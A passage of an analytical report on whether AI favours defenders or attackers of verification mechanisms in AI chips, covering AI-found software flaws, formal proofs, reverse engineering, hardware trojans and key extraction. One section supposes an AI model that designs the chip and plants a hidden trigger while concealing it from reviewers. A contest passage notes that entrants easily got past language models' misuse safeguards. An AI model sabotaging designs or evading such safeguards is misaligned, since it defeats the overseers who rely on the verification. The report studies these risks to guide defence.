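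After a bug report, the defender has to confirm that the flaw is real, check whether somebody has already reported it, write a repair, test that the repair breaks nothing else, and get it onto every chip. The defender has to do this for every serious flaw, but the circumventer only has to turn one flaw or a few in combination into an exploit (a working attack that does something useful, such as loading altered firmware).

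### Results for and against Firefox

The web browser Firefox offers the best comparison of the two kinds of help, because the same two models were used for both. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 22 security flaws in version 148 after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model. Version 150 fixed 271 that Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla rated 180 of the 271 as high severity, meaning ordinary use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger them.

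On the attacking side, Carlini and colleagues asked both models to write exploits for flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs programs embedded in web pages. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits.

From one model to the next, the count of repaired flaws rose about twelvefold and the count of exploits about ninetyfold. These ratios don't measure how much AI sped up either task, because Mozilla also improved the software that steers the model in the time between the two searches, and the exploit count may include several successes against the same flaw. But only a month before the announcement, Anthropic had written that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, and a single new model removed much of that difference. Even if AI eventually helps both sides equally, it may help one before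 the other.

Even a high-severity flaw may not be enough for an attack. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a confined process with few privileges, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to escape it. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes one defence that worked. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with one kind of shared object, so Mozilla's engineers made those objects unchangeable by default rather than continue to fix the escapes one at a time. When they later read the logs of the AI search, they saw that the model had tried this route many times and failed.

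Carlini and colleagues had a similar experience with Linux, where Mythos Preview found flaws in the kernel, the core of the operating system, that an attacker could trigger over a network. Several thousand scans did not produce a working exploit for any of these flaws, because other defences blocked the attacks. The model did better when it started with an ordinary user's access to the machine, and in nearly a dozen cases it combined two to four flaws to take full control.

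They conclude that AI weakens defences that only make an attack tedious, but not those that impose a hard barrier. An undocumented interface in a chip's firmware is only tedious to attack, and a model can work through it. Boot instructions in memory that nobody can rewrite are a hard barrier if they are correct.

Mozilla is optimistic that AI will help defenders. It argues that attackers used to have the advantage because they could spend months of expert labour finding one flaw that automatic tools had missed. If AI makes every flaw easy to find, that advantage shrinks, and because the number of flaws is finite, defenders can eventually find them all. This is the small-pool model applied to a very large program. The evidence is still incomplete. In May 2026 Mozilla wrote that it had not yet found all of Firefox's flaws. It also warns that programmers who rely on AI may write code too complicated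 for people to understand, and new flaws could then appear faster than anyone finds them.

### The Apple M5 exploit

In May 2026 the security firm Calif announced an exploit against Apple's M5 chip. Cult of Mac's *The iPhone and Mac security Apple spent 5 years building* reported that Mythos Preview had helped find bugs in the chip, and that Calif had taken five days to defeat security that Apple had spent five years developing. If AI had found a flaw in the circuits of one of the best-protected consumer chips, that would be bad news for any check built into a chip.

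Apple's protection, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE), guards against the many attacks that trick a program into reading or writing memory it should not touch. It builds on a feature of Arm processors that attaches a small tag to each block of memory and a matching tag to each pointer, the address through which a program reaches the block. The processor compares the tags whenever the program uses the pointer, and stops the program if they differ. The bug that allows such an attack may still be in the software, but it becomes much harder to exploit.

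According to Calif's *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, both flaws were in macOS, in the code that connects a Mac to two kinds of shared network folder. Apple fixed them in macOS 26.6. Calif combined the two software flaws in a way that the hardware protection failed to stop, but it did not report a flaw in the chip itself. A chip can therefore work as designed and still fail to protect the software running on it.

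The five-day figure is roughly right, since Calif's first report dated the discovery of the bugs to 25 April and the working exploit to 1 May. But Apple spent its five years on a defence against a whole class of attacks across its newest devices, whereas Calif needed one route through one version of macOS, and it started as a user already logged in to the machine. Calif also did not measure how long its experts would have taken without AI, so the case does not show how much AI sped up the work.

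According to Calif, Mythos Preview found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known types, and it helped throughout the work. The model had more difficulty getting past MIE because the protection was new, so Calif relied on human experts for that part. A smuggler with a subscription to a good model would presumably have found the bugs but not built the exploit, whereas a state could supply its own experts. Calif waited about two months after announcing the exploit to publish details of the flaws, because Apple first had to ship the fixes.

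### Firmware, drivers and chip designs

Chip verification depends on firmware. Unlike a browser, firmware often has secret source code, and far fewer people have studied it. That secrecy protects firmware less than it used to. Carlini and colleagues gave Mythos Preview programs in machine code only, had it reconstruct plausible source code, and then searched for flaws as before. They found some in firmware that let them take full control of smartphones. They did not say how many they found or name the products, because the makers had not yet repaired the flaws.

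*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that language models do best on software that resembles their training data, such as browsers and the Linux kernel, and worse on specialised code such as medical device firmware. Firmware for a GPU's security controller probably resembles medical device firmware more closely. The smartphone result is only weak evidence against this view, because a few successes without a record of failures do not give a success rate. If the verification firmware is open source, as the flexHEG proposal recommends, neither attackers nor defenders have to reconstruct the code.

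University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* describes the clearest recent case of a flaw in GPU drivers, the programs through which a computer controls its GPU. The researchers' attack, GPUBreach, took over a whole computer through an Nvidia RTX A6000 in under 20 seconds, and they confirmed the underlying driver flaw on other Nvidia GPUs too. The case shows that this software has serious flaws for an AI model to find, but it isn't evidence about how well AI can find them. GPUBreach would also do little to help the owner of the 20,000 chips circumvent verification, because the owner already controls the computers they sit in. The owner needs a flaw in the firmware that runs on the GPU itself and signs the attestations.

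Chip logic also starts as text. Engineers describe circuits in languages such as Verilog, and other software turns these descriptions into layouts for the factory. *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026), a survey, reports on VeriCWEty, a model that looks for known types of security weakness in Verilog. Of the weaknesses it flagged, 89 per cent were real, and it pointed to the right place in the code 96 per cent of the time. The first figure, called precision, indicates how much time engineers will waste on false alarms, but not how many weaknesses the model missed, which is what matters if a circumventer needs only one.

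*Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026) describes a method that picks out the parts of a chip design that matter for security, then has a language model check them for particular types of weakness. For each suspected flaw, the model writes a precise statement of how the circuit should behave, which other tools can then test. The baseline model was GPT-4o, released in 2024, so the results are weak evidence of what the strongest models of late 2026 can do.

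Builders have an advantage in searching chip designs for flaws because they have the Verilog, which a circumventer holding only the finished chip lacks. They lose this advantage if the design is public, and they must use it before the design freeze. According to the survey, hidden flaws also remain hard to find in packages that combine several pieces of silicon, as the leading AI chips do.

### How fast repairs follow

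Repair has fallen far behind AI's discovery of flaws. If defenders repaired every flaw as fast as AI found it, Anderson's result would apply, and the benefits of faster search to attackers and defenders might cancel out. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which listed 37,966 candidates by 2 November 2026. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 per cent as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers, some without outside review, and the maintainers had patched 629 of those, about one in eight.

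When Anthropic published earlier figures, Bruce Schneier found the low number of patches suspicious. In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that the company withheld the details and asked the public to trust it. The objection has some force because Anthropic sells the model. The later review by outside firms partly answers it, but the reviewers prioritized the findings that looked most serious, and the rest may contain more false alarms.

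Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the delay to a shortage of people to check, report and repair flaws. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports. Most of them are volunteers. Companies working on their own code did better. Customers of an Anthropic security product patched over 2,100 flaws in its first three weeks. Mozilla shipped 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025, but more than 100 people contributed code to that work.

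A chip maker that owns its firmware and pays its engineers should be closer to Mozilla than to the volunteers. Its difficulty begins after the patch is ready, because the chips' owner has to install it. Attackers can also learn from a patch where the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports tests on flaws that already had patches. Mythos produced eight distinct exploits from 21 kernel flaws, the slowest of which took about 5.7 hours, and another eight from 18 Firefox patches.

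Unlike ordinary users, a dishonest owner of AI chips would want a long gap between the release of a firmware fix and its installation. Suppose the verifier gives owners 30 days to install a fix, because updating 20,000 chips in a working data centre takes planning. An owner who can turn the fix into an exploit in six hours has more than 29 days to use it, and a good excuse for still running the old version.

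Attestation ends this grace period, because the verifier can reject the old firmware's fingerprint once the deadline passes. This helps only if the exploit has not already given the owner something that still works after the update, above all the private key. Designers can limit the damage by deriving the signing key from both the chip's secret and the firmware version, as AMD does in its server processors. Old firmware then cannot produce the new version's key. A shorter deadline also helps, though it puts a greater burden on honest owners.

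### How a formal proof works

Search can show that a flaw exists, but failing to find one never shows that none is left. A formal proof can, for the kinds of flaw it covers. Take the rule "no boot without a valid signature". The first step is to write it as a specification, a statement precise enough for a computer to handle. Let *m* be the firmware offered to the chip, *s* the signature that comes with it, and *k* the maker's public key. The specification is

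for every *m* and *s*: if boot(*m*, *s*) = start, then valid(*k*, *m*, *s*)

Testing cannot establish this. Firmware of just one kilobyte can take 2⁸¹⁹² different values, a number with 2,467 digits. A proof reasons about the program's structure instead. Suppose the boot program has three steps:

1. Check *s* against *m* and *k*, and store the answer as *r*.
2. If *r* is "yes", start *m*.
3. Otherwise halt.

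Only step 2 starts anything, and the program reaches step 2 only if *r* is "yes". If a separate proof shows that the check in step 1 returns "yes" only for valid signatures, then anything the program starts has a valid signature. This argument covers all 2⁸¹⁹² cases at once.

Now suppose an engineer adds a shortcut for repairs that starts *m* without checking its signature if *m* carries the label "recovery". Whoever writes the proof must then show that anything with this label has a valid signature. That is false, so the proof fails at the shortcut, which shows where the flaw is. A tester would have noticed the shortcut only by happening to try the right label.

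A proof about real firmware or chip logic may run to many thousands of lines, too many to trust that a person or an AI model got them all right. So its author writes it in a formal language, and a checker tests whether each line follows from earlier ones by a fixed list of logical rules. The core of the checker can be small, often a few thousand lines of code, and experts can study it thoroughly, so nobody has to trust the proof's author. If an unreliable AI model proposes a hundred wrong proofs and one correct one, the checker will accept only the correct one. Two rival states could each run their own checker on the same proof.

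Equal help from AI has a different effect when builders write proofs than when both sides search for bugs. AI can greatly reduce the work builders do to write a proof, but even a better model can't help an attacker find flaws the proof has ruled out. In the small-pool model, the proof sets the number of flaws of that kind to zero, so the rate of finding them stays at zero however much AI speeds up the search.

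### Proofs in practice

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this idea in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, which began in 2012. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a small drone and of an unmanned helicopter, Boeing's Little Bird. At the start of the programme, a team of professional hackers could easily take over the vehicles. In 2015 the hackers had six weeks with the rebuilt helicopter and started with access to part of its computer system, but they could not break out of that part to interfere with the flight.

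The rebuilt helicopter used seL4, a small operating-system kernel that keeps programs apart from one another. *seL4: Formal Verification of an OS Kernel* (2009) had presented a proof of the kernel's correctness. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C code, and the proof took around 20 person-years, including developing methods and tools. That much work explains why few companies followed. HACMS is encouraging for chip verification, but six weeks of human effort is a mild test compared with what a state can do by studying the same chips for years with AI.

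Compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine code, provide a stronger test of how well proven code resists automated search. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang and colleagues used randomly generated programs to look for wrong translations, and reported more than 325 bugs to the compilers' developers. One compiler, CompCert, had central stages that were proven correct. They used about six years of processor time testing it and found no mistakes in those stages, although they found some there in every other compiler they tested. The errors they found in CompCert were in its unproven parts.

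Nvidia already uses a lighter form of proof for some of its firmware. SPARK is a programming language, derived from Ada, in which engineers write down what each piece of code requires and guarantees, and automatic tools try to prove that the code complies. AdaCore, which sells the tools, reports that Nvidia began a trial in 2018 by rewriting two security-sensitive C programs in SPARK, and that by 2022 it had trained about fifty developers and was shipping products with SPARK components. Many projects stop at the level where the tools prove that a program will never make errors such as writing past the end of a piece of memory. That would rule out a large share of the flaws that Mythos Preview finds in C code, but not the recovery shortcut, which handles memory correctly while breaking the signature rule. To rule out the shortcut, an engineer has to write the signature rule into the specification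 and prove that the code follows it.

AI may reduce the work such proofs require. Bursuc and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models thousands of formal specifications and asked for programs with proofs. The models succeeded on 82 per cent of the tasks in Dafny, whose tools fill in much of the proof automatically, 44 per cent in Verus, which works with Rust, and 27 per cent in Lean, where the author has to supply more of the argument. On an older set of Dafny tasks, the best result had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. Most of these tasks are far smaller than a boot program, let alone a kernel. The models are now a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

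Writing a proof is almost entirely skilled work and involves no wait for manufacturing. If AI did it ten times faster, a project on the scale of seL4 would take two person-years instead of 20. Proofs would also be easier to renew each time the parties to an agreement revise the rules and the code changes. Companies already use automatic proof tools on selected parts of a chip. Writing the statements to be proved is one of the laborious steps, so the property-writing method in *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* helps builders as well as people hunting for bugs.

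### Flaws that a proof does not cover

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification, which may omit something the engineers wanted. The toy rule doesn't mention versions, so it allows a chip to start old firmware that has a valid signature and a known flaw. A program that always halts without starting any firmware also satisfies the rule. The checker accepts both because it checks only the written rule. AI does not yet remove this difficulty. *VERINA* (Ye et al., 2025) tested models on writing specifications as well as code and proofs. The best model wrote a sound and complete specification for only 51 per cent of the tasks, though the models tested were from 2025. Two states negotiating a treaty would also have to agree on what counts as training a forbidden model before anyone could write a formal specification of it.

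Proved code also has to work with code that nobody has proved. For example, the library that handles Firefox's encrypted connections has included code from HACL*, a collection of formally proved cryptographic programs, since 2017. Anthropic's list of flaws found by its models includes a serious memory error in the same library, in the part that negotiates the options for a connection. The proofs cover the mathematics of certain ciphers but not that negotiation, so an attacker has no reason to target the proved code.

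*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) found 16 bugs in three formally verified systems, each designed to keep several computers in agreement. Most were where the proved code met the unproved code around it, for example in the code that reads messages from the network. The others were in the specifications and the proof tools.

Languages that prevent memory errors have a similar limit. Code that interacts with hardware needs direct access to memory, so these languages let programmers switch the protection off in marked places. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found a memory error in one such place, in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language. This monitor is the software that keeps different customers' programs apart on one cloud computer. The model did not manage to build a working exploit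 from the error. Firmware interacts with hardware constantly, so it will always have some unprotected code, but its builders can keep that part small and concentrate their search there.

Finally, a proof about a program, including the seL4 proof, assumes that the processor carries out its instructions correctly. In January 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let a program read memory the processor should have kept from it. seL4's developers had to change the version for those processors, although nothing in the proof was wrong. An owner with the chip on a laboratory bench can also disturb its power supply at the moment when the boot program reads *r*. If the disturbance makes the program read "yes" instead of "no", the chip starts unsigned firmware, even though the proof of the program is still valid. Engineers can account for some such faults in their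 proofs, but only the ones they think of.

Proofs therefore leave a circumventer fewer places to look for flaws. The most important places in a verification chip are the signature check, the code that loads firmware and the code that signs attestations. All three could be small enough to prove correct, but a general-purpose GPU's whole software stack is still too large. This is a reason, beyond those Baker and colleagues give, to put the check in separate, simpler hardware.

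### Attacking cryptography

The signatures themselves already give defenders an advantage that would barely shrink if AI helped both sides equally. A typical signing key is a 256-bit number. The best publicly known way for an ordinary computer to work it out from the public key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps a second would need roughly ten trillion years. If AI made the attack a thousand times faster, it would still take roughly ten billion years. The defender could cancel that gain by lengthening the key slightly, which would add little computation to each signature.

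This holds as long as nobody finds a better method of attack. A large quantum computer would break today's common signatures, so designers of long-lived chips are moving to newer kinds that should resist one. AI might also help mathematicians find a shortcut, which would be a one-off discovery rather than a faster search of the same space.

Attackers therefore look for mistakes in the programs that carry out the cryptography. Carlini and colleagues found weaknesses in several of the world's most popular cryptography libraries, all caused by oversights in the implementation. The most relevant one for chip verification was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview built an exploit that forged certificates, the signed documents that prove a website's or device's identity. The signature's mathematics was sound, but the program accepted signatures it should have rejected.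 The same kind of mistake in a chip's boot code would let an owner load altered firmware without learning the maker's key. Anthropic's list also includes a memory error in one library's code for the newer, quantum-resistant signatures.

A signature check is a small program with a clear specification, so it is among the best candidates for a proof of correctness. If the builders prove it correct, the circumventer has to obtain a private key. The maker's key would let the circumventer sign any firmware, but the maker can keep that key locked in its own building. The key that signs a chip's attestations has to be inside the chip, which is in the owner's possession.

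## Reverse engineering chips and detecting hidden circuits

An owner who wants that key, or a way around a check whose design is secret, first has to learn how the chip works. Reverse engineering means working back from a finished chip to a description of its circuits. Verifiers also need it to confirm that a chip contains exactly the circuits in its published design, as does a prover who suspects that a rival's monitoring device is a spying tool.

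### From photographs to a circuit description

Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, survey 187 papers on the subject and describe reverse engineering a chip as five steps. A laboratory removes the package and strips the chip down layer by layer. A scanning electron microscope photographs each layer in small overlapping tiles. Software joins the tiles into one picture per layer and lines up the layers. It then marks every wire, contact and transistor, a step called segmentation. Finally, it traces the wires to produce a netlist, a list of the chip's logic gates and the connections between them.

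A gate is a tiny circuit that computes something like "A and B". Several hundred gates may form a counter or part of a signature check, but in the netlist they have no names and are mixed in with the rest. Somebody still has to turn the netlist into readable code, like the Verilog the designers wrote.

Machine learning has helped most with segmentation. Engineers once did it by hand on printed photographs, which is impractical for a chip with millions of transistors. Neural networks now pick out complex structures better than older image-processing methods, according to *Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026). But they need many labelled images, and a network trained on one chip often does badly on another because materials, shapes and microscope settings differ. Karadağ and colleagues expect that people will still have to correct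 the output.

The physical steps are slower to change. Stripping and imaging equipment costs millions of dollars, and one slip can ruin a chip, so a perfect result takes several samples. Public research also lags far behind the industry. Only four of the surveyed papers dealt with the type of transistor that chip makers introduced around 2012, which today's leading AI chips use in a much smaller form. Government laboratories may be well ahead, since most practical use of these methods is in national security. The published results also deserve some caution, because Karadağ and colleagues could reproduce the key results of only seven of the thirty papers that came with tools or data.

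### From a circuit description to its function

Language models have recently become useful for interpreting the netlist. *Verified Netlist-to-RTL Recovery with LLM Agents* (Efe, Uludag and Karpuzcu, 2026) presents LOCA, a system that cuts the netlist into pieces, each containing all the gates that determine the next value of a group of related registers (the chip's small stores of data). A separate copy of a language model rewrites each piece as compact code. A formal tool then either proves that the code does exactly what the gates do, or returns an example where they differ, and the model tries again. Other copies of the model combine the proven pieces, with a new proof at every step.

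A copy of the gates in another notation would pass these proofs too, so Efe and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the code also removed more than 60 per cent of the netlist's basic logical operations. In their main tests, 74 per cent of LOCA's runs succeeded, compared with 5 per cent when they gave a model the whole netlist at once. With the cheapest model, a run typically cost less than a dollar. Cutting the netlist into equally small pieces while ignoring the registers did not work at all. *RTLREX* (2026) also uses a language model to guide this kind of recovery.

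The largest circuit that LOCA's final version recovered had 4,909 gates, and one of four runs recovered it. An earlier version recovered a partial Intel 80386 processor with 20,794 gates in one of two runs, for about $25. At four to ten transistors per gate, the partial 80386 has roughly 80,000 to 200,000 transistors. A modern AI chip has over 200 billion, at least a million times as many.

The comparison exaggerates how safe a secret design is. Much of an AI chip is memory and thousands of copies of the same arithmetic circuits, which a circumventer can ignore. The part that matters is the controller that checks signatures and signs attestations. A simple processor core that could run the controller's firmware has tens of thousands of gates, about the size of LOCA's largest result. But the circumventer would first have to find that core among billions of transistors and extract a clean netlist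 of it. Efe and colleagues started from netlists that design software had produced, with every wire in place. If an imaging error had left out a wire, LOCA would have recovered the wrong circuit and proved it equivalent to the faulty netlist.

Designers can try to make the netlist harder to interpret. Rearranging the gates without changing what they compute hardly helped, since LOCA succeeded in 35 of 39 such runs. Logic locking adds gates that make the circuit work properly only with a secret key. LOCA recovered the locked circuits but not the original, unlocked ones. In a separate test, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol guessed the right key in 69 of 120 attempts, and Anthropic's models in 6 of 150. Efe and colleagues note that an attacker without a working chip cannot tell whether a guess is right. A dishonest factory might not have a working chip, but the owner of 20,000 could check the guess against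 one of them.

### Why publishing the design helps the verifier

Baker and colleagues say researchers still need to develop thoroughly vetted, open-source designs for secure boot and tamper protection. If a check's design is public, the circumventer has little left to learn by reverse engineering it. The circumventer might still image a chip to find where the private key is stored, but a published layout would already show that. The verifier still has to confirm that the chips in the data centre match the design, so better reverse-engineering tools would mostly help the verifier, even though both sides can use them.

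Publishing a mechanism's code also lets attackers search it for mistakes, so publication makes the most sense when the mechanism is small enough for its builders to prove it correct.

A verifier with the design also has an easier job than a circumventer without it, because it knows what it should find. If it has the layout file that the factory used, it can compare the photographs with the layout without working out what any gate does. If it has only the Verilog, it faces the matching problem that Baker and colleagues list as unsolved. Design software can turn the same Verilog into a vast number of different layouts, so the verifier would have to extract a netlist and prove that it computes the same thing as the Verilog. Factories usually keep the layouts of their building blocks secret, and the exceptions are mostly older manufacturing processes. An "open-source chip" may therefore have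 public Verilog but no public layout.

### Comparing a chip with its design files

*Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) tested how well a verifier could find hardware trojans added in the factory. The researchers had four chips from different manufacturing generations, from 90 to 28 nanometres, and their design files. They could not alter finished chips, so one team secretly changed ten places in each design file, and the other team had to find where the chip and file differed.

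A chip's logic consists of standard cells, small ready-made blocks that each hold one or a few gates. The searching team ground and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip and photographed the lowest layer, where the cells are. Software then compared each cell's picture with a reference picture of the cell type the design file listed there. It also checked for working cells in places where the file had only filler.

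| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | 36 hours |

Overall, the team found 37 of 40 changes, with 517 false alarms among 3.4 million cells, or about one in 6,600. At a minute each, one person could check them all in about nine hours. Dust and debris caused many of the false alarms. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, a single speck can hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometre chip.

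AI would not speed up this kind of inspection much, because the microscope takes up most of the time. The software needed only two to five hours per chip, so even instant analysis would make the whole job about 10 per cent faster. The 28-nanometre chip had about one square millimetre to photograph, while a leading AI chip has roughly 1,600. At the same pace, one microscope would take nearly seven years to photograph the AI chip, and it would have to work more slowly to resolve the much smaller cells. Faster microscopes exist, and a state could buy several. A separate verification chip of four square millimetres would take one microscope about six days at the same pace as the 28-nanometre chip.

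AI could help more with false alarms. At the 28-nanometre rate, inspecting an AI chip with ten billion cells would produce about 2.5 million false alarms, far too many for people to check one by one.

Because this imaging destroys the chip, a verifier can check only a sample. A trojan in the factory's masks, the stencils that print the circuits, appears in every chip made from them, so a single sample can reveal it. Sampling works less well if the owner has mixed a few altered chips in with the good ones. Suppose 200 of the 20,000 chips are altered. A random sample of *n* chips misses all 200 with a probability of about 0.99ⁿ, so the verifier has to destroy about 300 chips to have a 95 per cent chance of catching one. At 36 hours per chip, imaging even one square millimetre of each would take one microscope 15 months.

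### What the pictures can miss

After the team missed three changes, Ruhr University Bochum reported hopes that cleaner imaging and machine learning would make such changes detectable. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* and found that some of the difficulty lies in the cells themselves.

They compared cells by their vias, vertical contacts that appear as bright dots. Averaging 50 pictures of each cell type removed most of the dust and noise. They scored each pair of types by the share of vias in matching positions, so two cells that matched on 12 of 16 vias scored 0.75. On the 28-nanometre chip, five pairs of cells with different functions had vias in identical places and scored 1. Most of these pairs were opposites, such as a buffer, which passes on its input unchanged, and an inverter, which flips it.

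A trojan can exploit this. Dorschel and colleagues swapped two such cells in the layout of a small open-source processor, and the processor then gave every program full privileges. They did not manufacture the altered processor. A similar change in a chip's security controller could let any program read the private key. A simple test would probably expose their trojan, since it is always active, and hiding it behind a rare trigger would take many more swaps.

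Their remedy is to forbid the lookalike cells, which designers have to exclude before the design freeze. In the 28-nanometre design, excluding the nine lookalike cell types increased the chip's area by 0.013 per cent and its power use by 0.022 per cent. A factory could still insert a forbidden cell, but it would no longer resemble anything around it. On the original test, the new comparison method also caught all 24 replaced cells, including the three that Puschner and colleagues had missed. It cut false alarms about replaced cells at 28 nanometres from 343 to 91, but raised them at 65 nanometres from 6 to more than 5,000, because it misclassified bright spots in those pictures as vias.

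Designers can also try to leave no room for a trojan. *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* describes a contest at the 7-nanometre generation, in which four teams totalling 23 chip designers hardened layouts against three attackers. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the attackers could exploit.

Some alterations do not change the shape of a cell. A transistor's behaviour depends on its doping, the small amounts of other elements that the factory adds to the silicon. A factory can change the doping to keep a transistor permanently on or off while every wire and contact looks normal. In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues described such a trojan in a random-number generator, which would produce guessable keys and still pass its tests. Some microscope techniques reveal doping, but Dorschel and colleagues expect applying them to a whole chip to be costly and difficult.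 Photographs of the lowest layer also miss any change confined to the wiring above it, so the verifier has to strip and photograph the upper layers too.

### Trojans in the design itself

Checking that a chip matches its design will not reveal a trojan that is already in the design. Entrants in New York University's AI Hardware Attack Challenge planted flaws in the designs of processors and encryption circuits, and had to demonstrate that their attacks worked. According to NYU Tandon, some flaws leaked encryption keys, some gave access to protected memory, and others crashed the system. The two teams of undergraduates new to chip design probably could not have planted their flaws unaided. The most effective entries were automatic tools that analysed the code, chose a place for the flaw and inserted it with hardly any human help. Entrants also found it fairly easy to get round the language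 models' safeguards against misuse.

The contest shows that planting a trojan has become easier, but not how many of these flaws a careful reviewer would have caught. The evidence on AI detection is thin. *Unleashing GHOST* (2024) describes trojans that language models wrote and inserted automatically. The machine-learning detector hw2vec consistently missed them, but this result covers only one detector, and the language models, such as GPT-4, are now old. VeriCWEty, the model that flags weaknesses in Verilog, looks for known kinds of mistake, which a saboteur would try to avoid. A literature search found no detector with published detection and false-alarm rates for trojans written by current language models, so this section has no figures comparable to those for chip images.

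An attacker who plants a flaw in the design also has to get the altered code accepted. The builders of an open-source design can restrict who may change the code and record every change. These precautions do not help much if the attacker is someone the builders have allowed to make changes.

### If the designing AI planted the flaw

An AI model that writes most of a verification chip's design might plant a flaw in it, either because a state tampered with the model's training or because the model has aims of its own. The automatic tools in the contest suggest that a model could do this if it tried. For example, it might make the signature check accept any firmware that contains one particular 64-bit number. Ordinary testing would almost never find this, because a tester trying a billion random numbers a second would need nearly 600 years on average to hit the right one.

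Independent review is the cheapest defence. The signature check and the code around it may be only a few thousand lines, which an expert could read in a few weeks, and other AI models could search them for far less than the OpenBSD search cost. But a planted flaw is harder to find than an accidental one of the same size. In the small-pool model, builders find flaws at random, but a saboteur can hide one where reviewers rarely look and test it beforehand on publicly available models. Another copy of the designing model would be a poor reviewer, since it might conceal the flaw. Review works better if each state uses its own experts and its own model, because the designer then has to deceive both. Even then, a clean review does not prove that the code has no flaws.

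Reviewers can compare the design with a second one, written from the same specification by another team using a different model. A formal tool can then look for any input on which the two disagree, and it would find the 64-bit number without guessing. The parties could also build both versions and accept an attestation only if the two chips agree.

Having two teams design the chip separately roughly doubles the design work, which matters less if AI does most of it, and building both versions adds the cost of manufacturing a second chip. Comparing the designs may take little computation if they are small. The final proofs in a LOCA run took at most 251 seconds, but they compared a circuit with a rewritten version of itself, and designs from separate teams would differ much more. Separate teams can also make the same mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 versions of one program written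 independently in 1986, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than expected by chance. Two AI models trained on similar data may be at least as alike as two human teams, and whoever sabotaged one model might have sabotaged both.

Once a proof has been checked, no one has to trust the designer, even if the model that designed the chip also wrote the proof. If the specification allows only firmware with a valid signature to start, a design sabotaged to start other firmware cannot be proven to meet it, however rare the trigger.

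The specification takes the most work, because people have to write it or at least understand it thoroughly. If the suspect model wrote the specification, the flaw may be in it. Even a specification written in good faith can leave something out. For example, a specification that requires a key to be 256 bits long permits a generator whose keys the saboteur can guess, and one that describes only the chip's outputs permits a circuit that leaks the key through its power use. Reviewers who know what a saboteur would want can look for these flaws directly, so review is worth doing even when there is a proof.

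The proof covers only the Verilog, so the parties still have to check that the chip matches it. Companies routinely use formal tools to confirm that the netlist computes what the Verilog describes, and the verifier can photograph sample chips to check them against the layout. If a different party controls each of these steps, a saboteur has to get past all of them. Some proposals avoid much of the expense of these checks by not requiring a chip that both sides trust.

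## Physical tampering and the extraction of keys

The owner of the 20,000 chips might try to get a signing key out of one by measuring its power use, disturbing its circuits at a critical moment or tapping the wires that connect it to other parts. Much of the time and money in physical attacks and defences goes to things other than skilled work, but the symmetry argument depends on skilled work being the limit for both sides.

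An attacker needs sample chips to ruin, laboratory equipment, many attempts, and specialists who can tell why an attempt failed. Protecting the chip takes special materials, a factory that can build with them, a laboratory to certify the result and technicians to install it. AI probably speeds these up very unevenly:

| Side | What it needs | Does AI speed it up? |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Sample chips | No, though better analysis may ruin fewer |
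| Attacker | Equipment | Hardly, though cheaper instruments may become good enough |
| Attacker | Trial and error | Partly: AI can plan and interpret attempts, but each still takes bench time |
| Attacker | Specialist judgement | Yes |
| Defender | Materials | Partly: AI can narrow the candidates before anyone tests them |
| Defender | Manufacture | Hardly |
| Defender | Certification | The analysis and paperwork, but not the laboratory tests |
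| Defender | Installation | No |

These entries are judgements, not measurements. They suggest that AI helps most when an attacker is developing a new method, and helps much less when someone has to break or protect every chip.

### Cheap attacks on server processors

The best recent evidence comes from confidential computing, a feature of Intel and AMD server processors. The processor encrypts a cloud customer's data in memory so that the cloud company cannot read it, and attests to the software handling the data. Like chip verification, confidential computing is supposed to work on a machine owned by someone the verifier does not trust.

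In October 2025 researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack named after the "trusted execution environment", the protected part of such a processor. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes how they built an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between a memory module and its slot and lets an attacker observe the traffic to and from the processor. The traffic's encryption is deterministic, so repeated data produces recognisable patterns. The researchers used these patterns to recover an Intel attestation key from a machine with Intel's highest trust rating. They could then sign false statements about what any machine was running.

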